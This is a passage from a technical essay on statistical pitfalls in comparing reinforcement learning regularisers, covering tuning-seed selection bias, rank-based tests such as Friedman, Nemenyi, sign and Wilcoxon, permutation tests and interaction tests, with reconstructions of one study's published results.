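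It also assumes that runs at different strengths are independent. If the experimenter uses the same seeds for every strength and the results have correlation $r$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. This probably matters little, because the correlation of about 0.14 in Corazza and colleagues' experiments would reduce the bias by only 7%.

How the team used the seeds matters more. If $k$ of the $n$ reported runs also helped to choose the strength, the bias is

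$$1.03\,\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt k}{n}.$$

A ten-seed experiment that keeps the five seeds used for selection and adds five new ones has a bias of $0.23\sigma$, half the original. If all ten runs are new, $k$ is zero and the bias disappears.

Liu and colleagues may also have chosen one regularisation strength per task for all five sampled settings. Each choice would then use 25 runs instead of five, and the bias would be $0.21\sigma$, or 1.6 Welch standard errors for one base algorithm. A useless regulariser would still appear significantly better than the baseline about 35% of the time.

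### One strength for every task

Liu and colleagues partly address the problem in another appendix, where they repeat the comparison at the default settings. For each base algorithm, they use a single strength of each regulariser on all nine tasks. The table shows the number of combinations of base algorithm and task in which a regulariser improved on the baseline by their criterion.

| Method | Improved, strength tuned per task | Improved, one strength | Average z-score, one strength |
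|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 19 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0.48 |
| Entropy | 16 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 0.23 |
| L1 | 16 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0.22 |
| Baseline | | | 0.08 |
| Weight clipping | 11 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 0.03 |
| Dropout | 9 of 27 | 7 of 27 | −0.24 |
| Batch normalisation | 5 of 36 | 5 of 36 | −0.86 |

Weight clipping no longer beats the baseline, but L2 is still well ahead of it. Batch normalisation has no strength to tune, and its count is the same in both columns. The total for the four regularisers with four strengths each falls from 62 improvements to 43.

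With strengths tuned per task, all four methods were significantly better than the baseline (p < 0.01). Liu and colleagues give no p-values for the single strengths, but they can be reconstructed as before. With 180 scores per method and a typical standard deviation of 0.91, L2's lead of 0.40 is 4.2 standard errors. The leads of entropy regularisation and L1 have p-values of about 0.12 and 0.15. Only L2's lead is still significant, even in a test that treats every run as independent.

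Some of the lost improvements were probably real. A strength that suits Hopper may not suit Humanoid, and someone who can tune for each task would keep that benefit. Other improvements may have come from lucky seeds. New runs at the tuned strengths would show which improvements were real.

Using a single regularisation strength across environments can also put a regulariser at an unfair disadvantage. With SAC, L2 scores −0.06, about the same as the baseline's −0.04. Liu and colleagues point to SAC's reward scale, which is 20 times larger on HumanoidStandup than on Hopper. A fixed penalty therefore has roughly one-twentieth the weight on HumanoidStandup, relative to the rest of the training objective. The λ they used for SAC, 0.05, was also the largest they tried. Patterson and colleagues advise widening the range when the best value is at its edge, because a better value may lie outside it.

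The single strengths also carry some selection bias. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. If they took the best average over nine tasks with five seeds each, each average covered 45 runs, and the bias would be about $0.15\sigma$, a third of what it is with five runs. They also did not repeat the single-strength comparison at the sampled settings, so L2's lead there has not been checked in the same way.

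### Wrong orderings from few seeds

Even when every algorithm is tuned, choosing settings on a few seeds can rank the algorithms in the wrong order. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens with four algorithms on six small tasks. DQN and DeepQ use neural networks and differ only in the error function they minimise, while Q-learning and Expected Sarsa use simpler hand-designed features.

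The team ran every hyperparameter setting 250 times on every task, with 48 settings for each neural-network algorithm and 72 for each of the others. They treated the algorithms' ranking in this full dataset as correct. Then they simulated 10,000 papers by drawing fewer runs per setting and using them to tune each algorithm on each task. The table shows how often the simulated papers reported a wrong ranking.

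| Runs per setting | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Thirty runs per setting is far more than most studies use, yet on Acrobot more than a fifth of the simulated papers still had the order wrong. The same runs were apparently used both to choose the settings and to provide the final scores. The ten-run version is stated to take 2208 hours of computing, which is exactly the time needed for ten runs of every setting, leaving none for a separate evaluation.

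These percentages are not false positive rates, because an order of four algorithms is wrong if any two have changed places. Some of the errors would occur even without tuning, since a few runs give a poor estimate of a mean. The difference in performance between the algorithms also matters, and is probably why three runs are nearly enough on Cartpole.

Choosing a setting on few seeds may also select one that is worse than the best available, and rerunning it on new seeds cannot fix that. Patterson and colleagues measured the resulting loss in performance for DQN on six tasks. With ten seeds or fewer, the loss was several times larger when they chose a separate setting for each task than when they chose one setting for all six, which bases the choice on six times as many runs.

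### Tuning seeds and test seeds

The simulated papers resample existing runs. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, instead tuned agents on one set of seeds and trained new agents with the chosen settings on ten others. They repeated each search five times. The table shows their average results for PPO on Acrobot. Scores are negated returns, so lower is better. Random search draws settings at random and keeps the best. DEHB is an evolutionary search that screens settings with shortened training runs.

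| Tuning seeds per setting | Random search, tuning | Random search, test | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

Random search behaves much as the theory of maximisation bias predicts. With one tuning seed, the settings it chooses do far worse on the test seeds than they did during tuning. With three tuning seeds the gap is small, and with ten there is none.

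DEHB's results are more extreme and harder to explain. In three of the four rows, its settings score more than four times worse on the test seeds than on the tuning seeds. The gap also grows when the number of tuning seeds rises from one to five, although more seeds should shrink it. Eimer and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting to the tuning seeds, but luck alone cannot explain this one. If a run on Acrobot either succeeds with a score of about 80 or fails with the maximum of 500, a test average of 465 means that only one run in 12 succeeds. All five tuning seeds would then succeed about once in 250,000 tries, and the search had a budget equivalent to only ten full training runs. Something other than the seeds probably differed between tuning and testing.

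More tuning seeds did not reliably help on the second task, either. When Eimer and colleagues tuned SAC on Pendulum with random search, the test score was 168 with one tuning seed, 159 with three, 398 with five and 150 with ten. The score of 398 has a standard deviation of 486 over five searches, so one or two bad searches may have raised it. Eimer and colleagues suggest that using several seeds makes the search harder. An experimenter cannot assume that five tuning seeds make the tuning score trustworthy.

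They also warn against comparing a new method's score on its tuning seeds with a baseline's score on test seeds. This happens when a regulariser's best strength is scored on the same runs used to choose it, while the baseline is scored on runs that weren't used for selection.

### Fairer comparisons

The most familiar remedy is an equal tuning budget. If a study tries four strengths of L2, it could also try four learning rates for the baseline. The baseline might well improve, because in experiments by Eimer and colleagues, the worst value of a hyperparameter came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, DQN looks much worse than DeepQ on LunarLander when it uses settings tuned for another task, but it improves greatly after retuning. They recommend trying the same number of hyperparameter combinations for each algorithm.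 If one algorithm gets three values of one hyperparameter and two of another, an algorithm with a single hyperparameter would get six values. Patterson and colleagues would rather risk giving the baseline a small advantage, because researchers know their own method best.

Equal tuning budgets can still produce unequal bias. The bias is proportional to $\sigma$, so a method with twice the seed-to-seed spread gains twice as much from choosing its best result. The bias also depends on how similar the options are. Choosing among four nearly identical L2 strengths produces the full $0.46\sigma$, but choosing among four learning rates produces almost no bias if only one of them works.

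Fresh seeds remove the bias in the reported score, however much each side was tuned. The experimenter chooses a strength using one set of runs, discards those scores, and reports new runs at the chosen strength. Running five new seeds for each of the four regularisers in each of the 100 cells would take 2000 runs. Tuning each regulariser over four strengths in every cell, with five seeds per strength, would already have taken 8000.

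An experimenter who has kept all the tuning runs does not need extra ones. For each of the five seeds, the experimenter chooses the strength that does best on the other four and records the held-out seed's score at that strength. The average of these five scores is an unbiased estimate of the expected score after tuning on four seeds, because no recorded score was used to choose its own strength.

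Testing on fresh seeds still doesn't account for uncertainty in the choice of strength, since another round of tuning might have chosen a different one. Patterson and colleagues propose a bootstrap that resamples the runs at every setting, takes the highest average, and repeats this many times. This shows how much the result of tuning varies, but it does not remove the bias from picking the highest average. Resampling adds noise to each average, so with five runs per strength and four equally good strengths, the bias grows from $0.46\sigma$ to about $0.62\sigma$. Scoring each chosen strength only on runs left out of the resample would avoid this bias.

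The experimenter can also sample the regularisation strength λ at random, along with the learning rate and other hyperparameters, and count every run. This removes the bias from selecting the best strength, but it measures the average effect across the sampled range instead of the effect after tuning. If half of the strengths in the range raise the z-score by 0.5 and the other half lower it by 0.5, the average effect is zero, while successful tuning gives 0.5. The average is more useful to someone who will pick a strength without tuning, and the tuned result, measured on fresh seeds, is more useful to someone who can run a search. The average also applies only to the chosen range, because a range that includes many excessive strengths can make a useful regulariser look harmful.

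## Average ranks and how to test them

Z-scores and scaled returns put tasks on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects the result. Ranks avoid that choice because they depend only on which method did better. Liu and colleagues use ranks as a third way to compare methods.

### From returns to ranks

In each cell, Liu and colleagues average every method's return over the five seeds, then order the methods from 1 (the highest average) to 7 (the lowest). If $r_{jc}$ is the rank of method $j$ in cell $c$, its average rank over $C$ cells is

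$$\bar R_j=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} r_{jc}.$$

The published averages fit one ranking per cell, although the description also includes a mean "over all seeds" at the last step, which could mean a separate ranking for each seed.

Ranks do not change if a designer adds a constant to the reward. A method that comes last in every cell also does not affect the other methods' ranks, however badly it fails, but it would raise their z-scores.

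Ranks ignore the size of a difference. With A2C on the easy tasks at the default settings, dropout reached 0.85% of the best method's return and batch normalisation reached 0.00%. Both methods failed, but dropout's average rank is a full place better than batch normalisation's. With SAC at the defaults, all seven methods averaged between 88% and 97% of the best return, but their average ranks range from 2.78 to 5.33.

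A method that finishes between two others can also change the gap between their average ranks. In the earlier example with two learning rates, the baseline beat L2 by 200 points at the low rate and lost by 200 at the high rate. Batch normalisation finished between them at the low rate and last at the high rate. The baseline therefore ranks 1 and 2, and L2 ranks 3 and 1, so the baseline leads by half a place on average, whereas the two would tie without batch normalisation.

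The table gives the published totals over all four base algorithms. The last column recalculates the sampled-settings totals with equal weight for each cell.

| Method | Default settings | Sampled settings, published | Sampled settings, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.36 | 2.58 | 2.63 |
| L1 | 3.39 | 2.86 | 2.88 |
| Weight clipping | 3.31 | 3.52 | 3.54 |
| Entropy | 3.06 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
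| Baseline | 4.67 | 4.14 | 4.07 |
| Dropout | 4.74 | 5.12 | 5.09 |
| Batch normalisation | 5.92 | 5.55 | 5.56 |

At the sampled settings, the order is the same as for z-scores.

#### Two problems with the totals

The published totals for the sampled settings give the easy tasks a weight of one third and the hard tasks two thirds. For A2C, the baseline's average rank is 2.70 on the easy tasks and 4.13 on the hard ones, and the published total is 3.65, which is (2.70 + 2 × 4.13)/3. Those weights are correct for the default experiment, which has three easy tasks and six hard ones, but the sampled experiment has two easy tasks and three hard ones. The weights should therefore be 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the total 3.56. The z-scores and scaled returns use the correct weights. The mistake slightly favours regularisation, because regularisation helps most on hard tasks. Entropy regularisation's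 lead over the baseline is 0.39 places in the published table and 0.33 with the correct weights.

A different problem is that TRPO has no dropout runs, so its ranks go from 1 to 6, while those of the other base algorithms go from 1 to 7. With TRPO, last place adds 6 to a method's total instead of 7, and the average rank in a cell is 3.5 instead of 4. These lower ranks count toward the totals of every method except dropout.

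This reverses one comparison at the default settings, where dropout's total of 4.74 looks slightly worse than the baseline's 4.67. On the three base algorithms that have dropout runs, the baseline averages 4.81, so dropout is slightly ahead. The difference is far too small to matter, but experimenters can avoid the problem by comparing two methods only in the cells they share. They can also rescale each rank to $(r-1)/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of methods in the cell, so that first place is always 0 and last place is always 1.

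### A p-value from three tasks

Liu and colleagues test each regulariser's ranks against the baseline's. For A2C on the three easy tasks at the default settings, readers can reconstruct the individual ranks from the published averages and p-values.

Entropy's average of 1.00 means it came first on all three tasks. Batch normalisation's 7.00 means it always came last, so dropout's 6.00 means it was always sixth. The baseline's ranks must therefore lie between 2 and 5, and its average of 3.33 means they add up to 10. They could be 5, 3 and 2, or 4, 4 and 2, or 4, 3 and 3, but only 5, 3 and 2 give the published p-value of 0.12 against entropy. The remaining averages and p-values then fit only one arrangement, apart from the order of the tasks, which is arbitrary.

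| Method | Reconstructed ranks | Paired t-test | Welch's t-test | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5, 3, 2 | | | |
| Entropy | 1, 1, 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| L2 | 2, 2, 4 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| L1 | 3, 5, 5 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Weight clipping | 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Dropout | 6, 6, 6 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Batch normalisation | 7, 7, 7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

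The caption of the published table names Welch's test, but a paired t-test on the three tasks reproduces all six p-values. Welch's test reproduces only the three for methods whose rank never changes, where the two tests coincide. For L2, the calculation is short. Its differences from the baseline are 3, 1 and −2 places, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 2.52. This gives

$$t=\frac{0.67}{2.52/\sqrt3}=0.46,$$

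and p = 0.69 with 2 degrees of freedom. The same kind of reconstruction works for TRPO on the easy tasks, where a paired test matches all five published p-values.

A paired test is better for ranks. When one method moves up, another must move down, so two methods' ranks in the same cell tend to be negatively correlated. If every order of seven methods is equally likely, the correlation is −1/6. Welch's test assumes the ranks are independent, so it underestimates the variance of their difference by a seventh.

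The p-values for the sampled settings include 0.00 for dropout with TRPO, a combination that has no ranks. This is another sign that the code and its description differ, and the code may have tested a placeholder.

Entropy regularisation ranked first on all three tasks, the best possible result, yet its p-value is 0.12. With three tasks, a difference must exceed 4.30 standard errors to be significant, and entropy's lead over the baseline is 2.65. All the variation in the differences comes from the baseline's rank. If the baseline had come second on every task, each difference would be 1, and both the standard error and p would be zero. A lead of one place on every task would therefore count as stronger evidence than the actual leads of four, two and one.

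This happens because the t-test assumes normally distributed differences, and three whole numbers are not enough to justify that assumption. A test that uses only which method did better on each task gives p = 0.25 in both cases, because if the two methods were equally good, the probability that the same one would do better on all three tasks is 2/8.

### Three metrics and three p-values

The choice of metric decides whether entropy regularisation is significantly better than the baseline at the sampled settings.

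| Metric | Entropy | Baseline | Scores per method | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average z-score | 0.17 | 0.03 | 500 | 0.01 |
| Scaled return | 84.6 | 81.5 | 500 | 0.04 |
| Average rank | 3.75 | 4.14 | 100 | 0.10 |

Entropy leads on all three metrics, but its lead on ranks is not significant at the 5% level. This is partly because the rank test counts each cell once, while the other two tests count every run.

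The metrics also measure different things. With PPO, entropy and the baseline have the same average z-score, −0.03. Entropy's scaled return is two points lower (75.4 against 77.4), but its average rank is about a third of a place better (4.37 against 4.69). Neither difference is significant, but an experimenter who used only one metric could report a tie, a small loss or a small gain, depending on the metric.

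The disagreement is larger for L2 with A2C. L2's mean scaled return is 83.6, compared with 71.2 for the baseline (p = 0.00), and the z-scores lead to the same conclusion. The test on ranks, however, gives p = 0.43. L2 improved returns a lot on the hard tasks but often finished behind the baseline on the easy ones, and a narrow loss counts as much as a large gain in the ranks. Scaled returns are a reasonable basis here for choosing a method with high returns, while ranks are better for choosing one that usually wins.

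The conclusions about L2, L1 and weight clipping over all four base algorithms are the same for all three metrics. L2 and L1 have p-values of 0.00 on each metric, and weight clipping has 0.00, 0.00 and 0.03. Experimenters who compute several metrics should choose the main one before they see the results, because the lowest of three p-values is more likely to fall below 0.05 by chance than the p-value of a metric chosen in advance.

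### The Friedman test

Comparing every method with every other one takes many tests. The Friedman test first asks whether there is any difference among the methods at all. Its null hypothesis is that all possible orders of the $m$ methods are equally likely in each cell. Each method's ranks should then add up to about $n(m+1)/2$ over $n$ cells. The test measures how far the actual rank sums $R_j$ are from that value:

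$$S=\frac{12}{nm(m+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(R_j-\frac{n(m+1)}{2}\right)^2.$$

If the null hypothesis is true and $n$ is not too small, $S$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. With two methods, the test reduces to counting how often each one wins.

SAC at the sampled settings makes a good example, because all seven methods work reasonably well. Multiplying the published averages by the number of cells gives these rank sums over 25 cells:

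| Method | Rank sum | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 76 | 3.04 |
| Batch normalisation | 84 | 3.36 |
| L1 | 97 | 3.88 |
| Entropy | 98 | 3.92 |
| Dropout | 106 | 4.24 |
| Baseline | 117 | 4.68 |
| Weight clipping | 122 | 4.88 |

Each sum should be about 100 under the null hypothesis. The squared differences from 100 add up to 1654, so

$$S=\frac{12\times1654}{25\times7\times8}=14.2,$$

and p is about 0.03. The same calculation gives $S\approx80$ for A2C, with a p-value near zero, but batch normalisation's last places account for 58% of that total. A significant Friedman test may therefore show only that one method is very bad.

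The test also treats the 25 cells as independent, so the p-value of 0.03 is probably too low for a claim about new tasks.

### Nemenyi's critical difference

A significant Friedman test does not identify which methods differ. The usual follow-up is the Nemenyi test, which declares two methods different if their average ranks are at least one *critical difference* apart:

$$\mathrm{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{m(m+1)}{6n}}.$$

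The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between two average ranks when every order is equally likely. A single rank then has variance $(m^2-1)/12$, and two ranks in the same cell have covariance $-(m+1)/12$. The variance of their difference is therefore

$$\frac{2(m^2-1)}{12}+\frac{2(m+1)}{12}=\frac{m(m+1)}{6},$$

and averaging over $n$ cells divides it by $n$. The multiplier $q$ grows with the number of methods to allow for the number of pairs. For seven methods at the 5% level, it is 2.95.

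Researchers often draw the result as a *critical difference diagram*, which places the methods along a line by average rank and uses a bar to join those that do not differ significantly. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) calls this diagram the main tool for comparing many methods on many datasets.

With 25 cells and seven methods, the critical difference is 1.80. Of the 21 pairs in the SAC example, only L2 and weight clipping differ by more than that, at 1.84. L2's lead of 1.64 over the baseline is not significant.

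Comparing each variant only with the baseline takes six comparisons instead of 21. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) distinguishes Nemenyi's test, which compares all pairs, from procedures that compare each method with a single control. A simple correction for six comparisons lowers the threshold to 1.61, which makes L2's lead over the baseline significant.

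Nemenyi's test has especially low power when comparing many methods. In *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, Painsky (2025) applied it to a published comparison of classification algorithms on 121 datasets. Of the 36 algorithms he examined, 28 were not significantly worse than the top one.

### When other methods decide the comparison

Adding a method C to the comparison can change the test result for A and B, even if the returns of A and B stay the same. This is because the critical difference depends on the number of methods, and average ranks depend on where the other methods finish. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows with examples that this dependence on other methods can create a significant difference or hide one.

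In their first example, Benavoli and colleagues compare two classifiers, A and B, on 20 datasets. A has an accuracy of 50% and B 80% on ten of them, and the accuracies are reversed on the other ten. The two have the same average accuracy, and a t-test, a sign test and a Wilcoxon test all give p = 1. They then add three more classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy, datasets 1–10 | Rank | Accuracy, datasets 11–20 | Rank | Average rank |
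|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 80 | 3 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 50 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 4 | 45 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 3 | 85 | 2 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 2 | 90 | 1 | 1.5 |

The average ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5 places, which exceeds the threshold of 1.4, so the test finds a significant difference even though their accuracies haven't changed. When B beats A, the three new classifiers all finish between them, so B is four places ahead, but when A beats B, none of them finishes in between, so A is one place ahead.

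The opposite happens in their second example. A's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and B's with mean 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. On 20 datasets, a sign test detects the difference 94% of the time. When Benavoli and colleagues add three much better classifiers, with means of 5, 6 and 7, the mean-ranks test detects the difference between A and B only 4.6% of the time.

The new classifiers almost always take the top three places, so A and B compete for fourth and fifth, and their average ranks can differ by at most one place. With five methods and no correction for multiple tests, the threshold for a significant difference is $1.96\sqrt{30/120}=0.98$. To reach it, B must beat A on all 20 datasets. B wins on any one dataset with probability 0.86, so this happens about 4% of the time. A sign test would find a significant difference with only 15 wins out of 20.

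Batch normalisation has a milder effect of this kind in the regularisation study. Its average rank with A2C at the sampled settings is 6.96, so it came last in all but one or two cells and hardly affected the other methods' ranks. But including it raises the number of methods from six to seven, which makes the critical difference for any two of the other methods 19% larger.

These examples are extreme, but Benavoli and colleagues find the same problem in real data. They compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets, including naive Bayes and a refinement called hidden naive Bayes. When they ranked these two alongside two of the other five, the difference in average ranks was significant for seven of the ten possible choices. A Wilcoxon test on the two alone gives p = 0.0002 regardless of which others are included.

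The choice of other methods in the comparison can also favour a researcher's own method. Suppose a new method and a rival each win on half of 20 datasets, and the researcher adds four slightly weaker versions of the new method. The new method comes second when the rival wins, but the rival comes sixth when the new method wins, because the four added versions also beat it. The new method's average rank is then 1.5 and the rival's is 3.5, a gap that exceeds the critical difference of 1.69.

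This can happen unintentionally. L2, L1 and weight clipping all limit the size of the weights, so they may succeed and fail in the same cells. If they do, entropy regularisation could drop three places in a cell where limiting the weights helps, while L2 might be only one place behind it in a cell where entropy regularisation does best.

*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) gives an example from time-series classification in which replacing one of the other classifiers moved DrCIF ahead of InceptionTime in average rank and made the difference between them significant. The paper recommends ordering methods by a statistic that does not depend on which other methods are compared.

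### Tests that use only two methods

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing A and B using only their results. The *sign test* counts the tasks on which A beats B. If the methods are equally good, each is equally likely to win on any task, so the number of wins follows a binomial distribution.

The default-setting ranks for A2C contain enough information for a sign test on all nine tasks. On the six hard tasks, entropy and L2 both have an average rank of 1.50, which is possible only if they took the top two places every time, so both beat the baseline on all six. On the easy tasks, according to the reconstruction, entropy beat the baseline on all three and L2 on two. In total, entropy beat the baseline on nine tasks out of nine (p = 2/512 = 0.004) and L2 on eight (p = 20/512 = 0.04). The same method that had p = 0.12 on three tasks has strong evidence on nine, and the sign test does not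 assume normality.

The sign test ignores how large each win is. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* partly accounts for size by ranking the differences between A and B by absolute value and comparing the ranks of A's wins with those of its losses. Suppose A leads by 3, 5, 12, 20 and 30 points of scaled return on five tasks and trails by 2 points on a sixth. With five wins and one loss, the sign test gives p = 0.22. Wilcoxon's test gives p = 0.06 because the loss is the smallest difference. If the loss were the largest difference, Wilcoxon's test would give p = 0.44, and the sign test's result would not change.

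The Wilcoxon test usually has more power than the sign test, but it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically around their centre and are comparable across tasks. With raw returns, nearly all of the largest differences would come from HumanoidStandup. Applying the test to scaled returns avoids this but again requires choosing a scale. The sign test needs neither symmetry nor a common scale.

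Both tests assume independent differences, so the 25 cells of one base algorithm should not count as 25 separate wins or losses. Averaging the differences over settings leaves five values, which are too few for either test to reach the 5% level.

An experimenter who runs several two-method tests still has to correct for their number, so the result for one pair can again depend on which other methods are included. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* points out that adding a weak version of a method can make another pair lose its significance under Holm's correction. That pair's p-value stays the same, but the correction sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests.

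### A permutation test on mean ranks

Average ranks can still serve as a summary if the test obtains its null distribution from the data. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose such a test. To compare A and B, they:

1. rank all the algorithms on each task and compute the difference between the mean ranks of A and B;
2. pool the runs of A and B on each task and randomly divide them into two new groups;
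3. compute the ranks again, with the other algorithms unchanged, and record the new difference;
4. repeat this thousands of times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

The other algorithms still affect how many places separate the winner from the loser, but they affect the shuffled data in the same way. The test therefore avoids the fixed threshold that made the mean-ranks test so weak in Benavoli and colleagues' second example. It also uses the individual runs, so it accounts for seed noise in the ranks.

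Its null hypothesis is that the runs of A and B are interchangeable on every task. In Benavoli and colleagues' first example, each classifier is far better on half the datasets. Repeated runs could give a significant result there because the null hypothesis is false, even though neither classifier is better overall. The test also shuffles runs within tasks and treats the tasks as given, so its result applies only to the tasks in the experiment.

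Chan and colleagues also compute confidence intervals for mean ranks by resampling the runs. These intervals need some care near the best and worst possible ranks. An algorithm that ranks first on every task cannot rank any better in a resample, so its interval extends only toward worse ranks.

They designed these tools mainly to compare reliability, such as how much performance varies between runs or how bad the worst runs are. They trained five algorithms on seven continuous-control tasks, with 30 runs each. SAC and TD3 had similar median performance during training, and both were better than the other three. But SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. On Atari games, Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, while IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. Ranking the algorithms by returns alone would not have shown these differences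 in reliability.

### Which method is most likely to win?

A method can have a low average rank without winning often. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (Painsky, 2026) gives an example with three algorithms and five datasets. One algorithm comes first once and second four times, so its average rank is 1.8. Another comes first twice and third three times, so it has more wins but a worse average rank of 2.2.

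Painsky argues that researchers choosing an algorithm for a new dataset should care about its probability of winning there. The obvious estimate is its share of past wins, but this ignores close finishes. He therefore gives some weight to lower places:

$$\hat p_j=\frac{1}{n}\left(w_1 r_j^{(1)}+w_2 r_j^{(2)}+w_3 r_j^{(3)}\right),$$

where $r_j^{(k)}$ is the number of datasets on which algorithm $j$ came $k$th, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. To choose the weights, he leaves out one dataset at a time and checks how well the estimate from the others predicts its winner. If a few algorithms dominate, nearly all the weight goes to first places. If the algorithms are evenly matched, second and third places matter almost as much.

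He tested the method on TabZilla, a published benchmark of difficult datasets. CatBoost and XGBoost won equally often, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost only five. The new estimate puts XGBoost first, with a 28% chance of winning, and gives CatBoost 24%. On held-out datasets, the method's average loss was 1.78, compared with 1.86 for counting wins. This means it typically gave the actual winner a probability of about 17% instead of 16%, a small but statistically significant improvement.

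Painsky's comparison with the Borda count is less convincing. The Borda count gives $m-1$ points for first place, $m-2$ for second, and so on, so an algorithm's total is $n(m-\bar R_j)$. With complete rankings, it must therefore put algorithms in the same order as the average rank. Yet Painsky reports different orders for the same study, with CatBoost second by average rank and ResNet second by Borda count. He may have computed the Borda count from only the top few places. The Borda count's poor results in his experiments are therefore not good evidence against average ranks.

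He also advises leaving out algorithms that are not serious contenders, because they add noise to the rankings. That would help in the regularisation study, where batch normalisation nearly always fails with A2C. But it is better to decide which algorithms to leave out before seeing the results, because an experimenter who decides afterwards can choose a set that favours one method.

#### A set of possible winners

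The estimated winner may owe its position to luck. In his 2025 paper, Painsky gives a set of algorithms that contains the most probable winner with a chosen level of confidence. If the leading algorithm won a share $\hat p_1$ of $n$ datasets, the 95% set for large samples contains every algorithm whose share of wins is within

$$D=2\times1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}}$$

of the leader's. In the comparison of 36 classifiers, random forest won on 25.6% of the datasets, AdaBoost on 13.7% and k-nearest neighbours on 7.7%. The formula gives a margin of about 16 percentage points, so only random forest and AdaBoost remain. Painsky reports the same two from a version of the method for smaller samples. Nemenyi's test, by contrast, could not separate 28 algorithms from the top. The two results answer different questions, since an algorithm can have a good average rank without ever being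 likely to win.

With few datasets, the set can be too large to be useful. On TabZilla, it contained every algorithm. L2 would also stay in the set on the nine default tasks with A2C. According to the ranks, entropy regularisation won on six tasks and L2 on three, but the margin is about 62 percentage points. The formula is only a rough guide here because there are just nine tasks and they are not a random sample.

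*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) addresses the related problem of finding a set of plausible ranks for each method instead of a set of plausible winners. Adding these sets to a table of average ranks would be useful, because readers can't tell from averages such as 2.58 and 2.86 how easily the two methods could change places.

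## Difficulty levels, totals and many tests at once

Liu and colleagues report every metric separately for easy and hard tasks, and conclude that regularisation helps more on the hard ones. That conclusion needs a separate test of whether the improvement from regularisation differs between the two groups.

### Which tasks are hard

Liu and colleagues roughly sort the nine tasks by difficulty. They call Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah easy because agents learn them more readily. Ant, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup are hard because they have more possible states and actions and need more training. The three RoboSchool tasks take even longer. The on-policy algorithms train for 5 million steps on the easy tasks and for 20 to 100 million on the hard ones. The division is less clear with SAC, which trains for 3 million steps on both HalfCheetah and Ant.

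The sampled-settings experiment leaves out HalfCheetah and the RoboSchool tasks, so it compares only two easy tasks with three hard ones. The groups also differ in ways other than difficulty. For example, Hopper and Walker move only in a vertical plane, while the other three bodies move in three dimensions. Even a reliable difference between the groups would therefore not show that difficulty is the cause.

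L2 shows the pattern most clearly. Its average z-score on the easy tasks is 0.24, the same as the baseline's. On the hard tasks it is 0.61, which is 0.72 above the baseline's −0.11. By the team's criterion, L2 improved on the baseline in 6 of the 40 easy cells and 34 of the 60 hard ones.

### Testing the difference between two gains

Comparing the p-values, 0.99 on the easy tasks and 0.00 on the hard ones, does not test whether the effects differ, because a significant and a non-significant result can come from nearly equal effects. *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, an article on teaching statistics, uses an invented example with two drugs. Drug A improves performance by 25 seconds with a standard error of 10 (p = 0.012), and drug B by 10 seconds with the same standard error (p = 0.32). The difference between the drugs is 15 seconds with a standard error of 14, so p is about 0.29. *It’s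 not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that even p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two identical experiments are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that only 29% of studies of whether a treatment affects the sexes differently tested that difference. Most of the others compared the separate conclusions for males and females instead.

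The right test is an *interaction test*. For methods A and B, it estimates

$$I=(\bar z_{A,\text{hard}}-\bar z_{B,\text{hard}})-(\bar z_{A,\text{easy}}-\bar z_{B,\text{easy}})$$

and divides it by its standard error. With $n$ scores per method in each group and a standard deviation of $s$ within methods,

$$\mathrm{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{\text{hard}}}+\frac{2}{n_{\text{easy}}}}.$$

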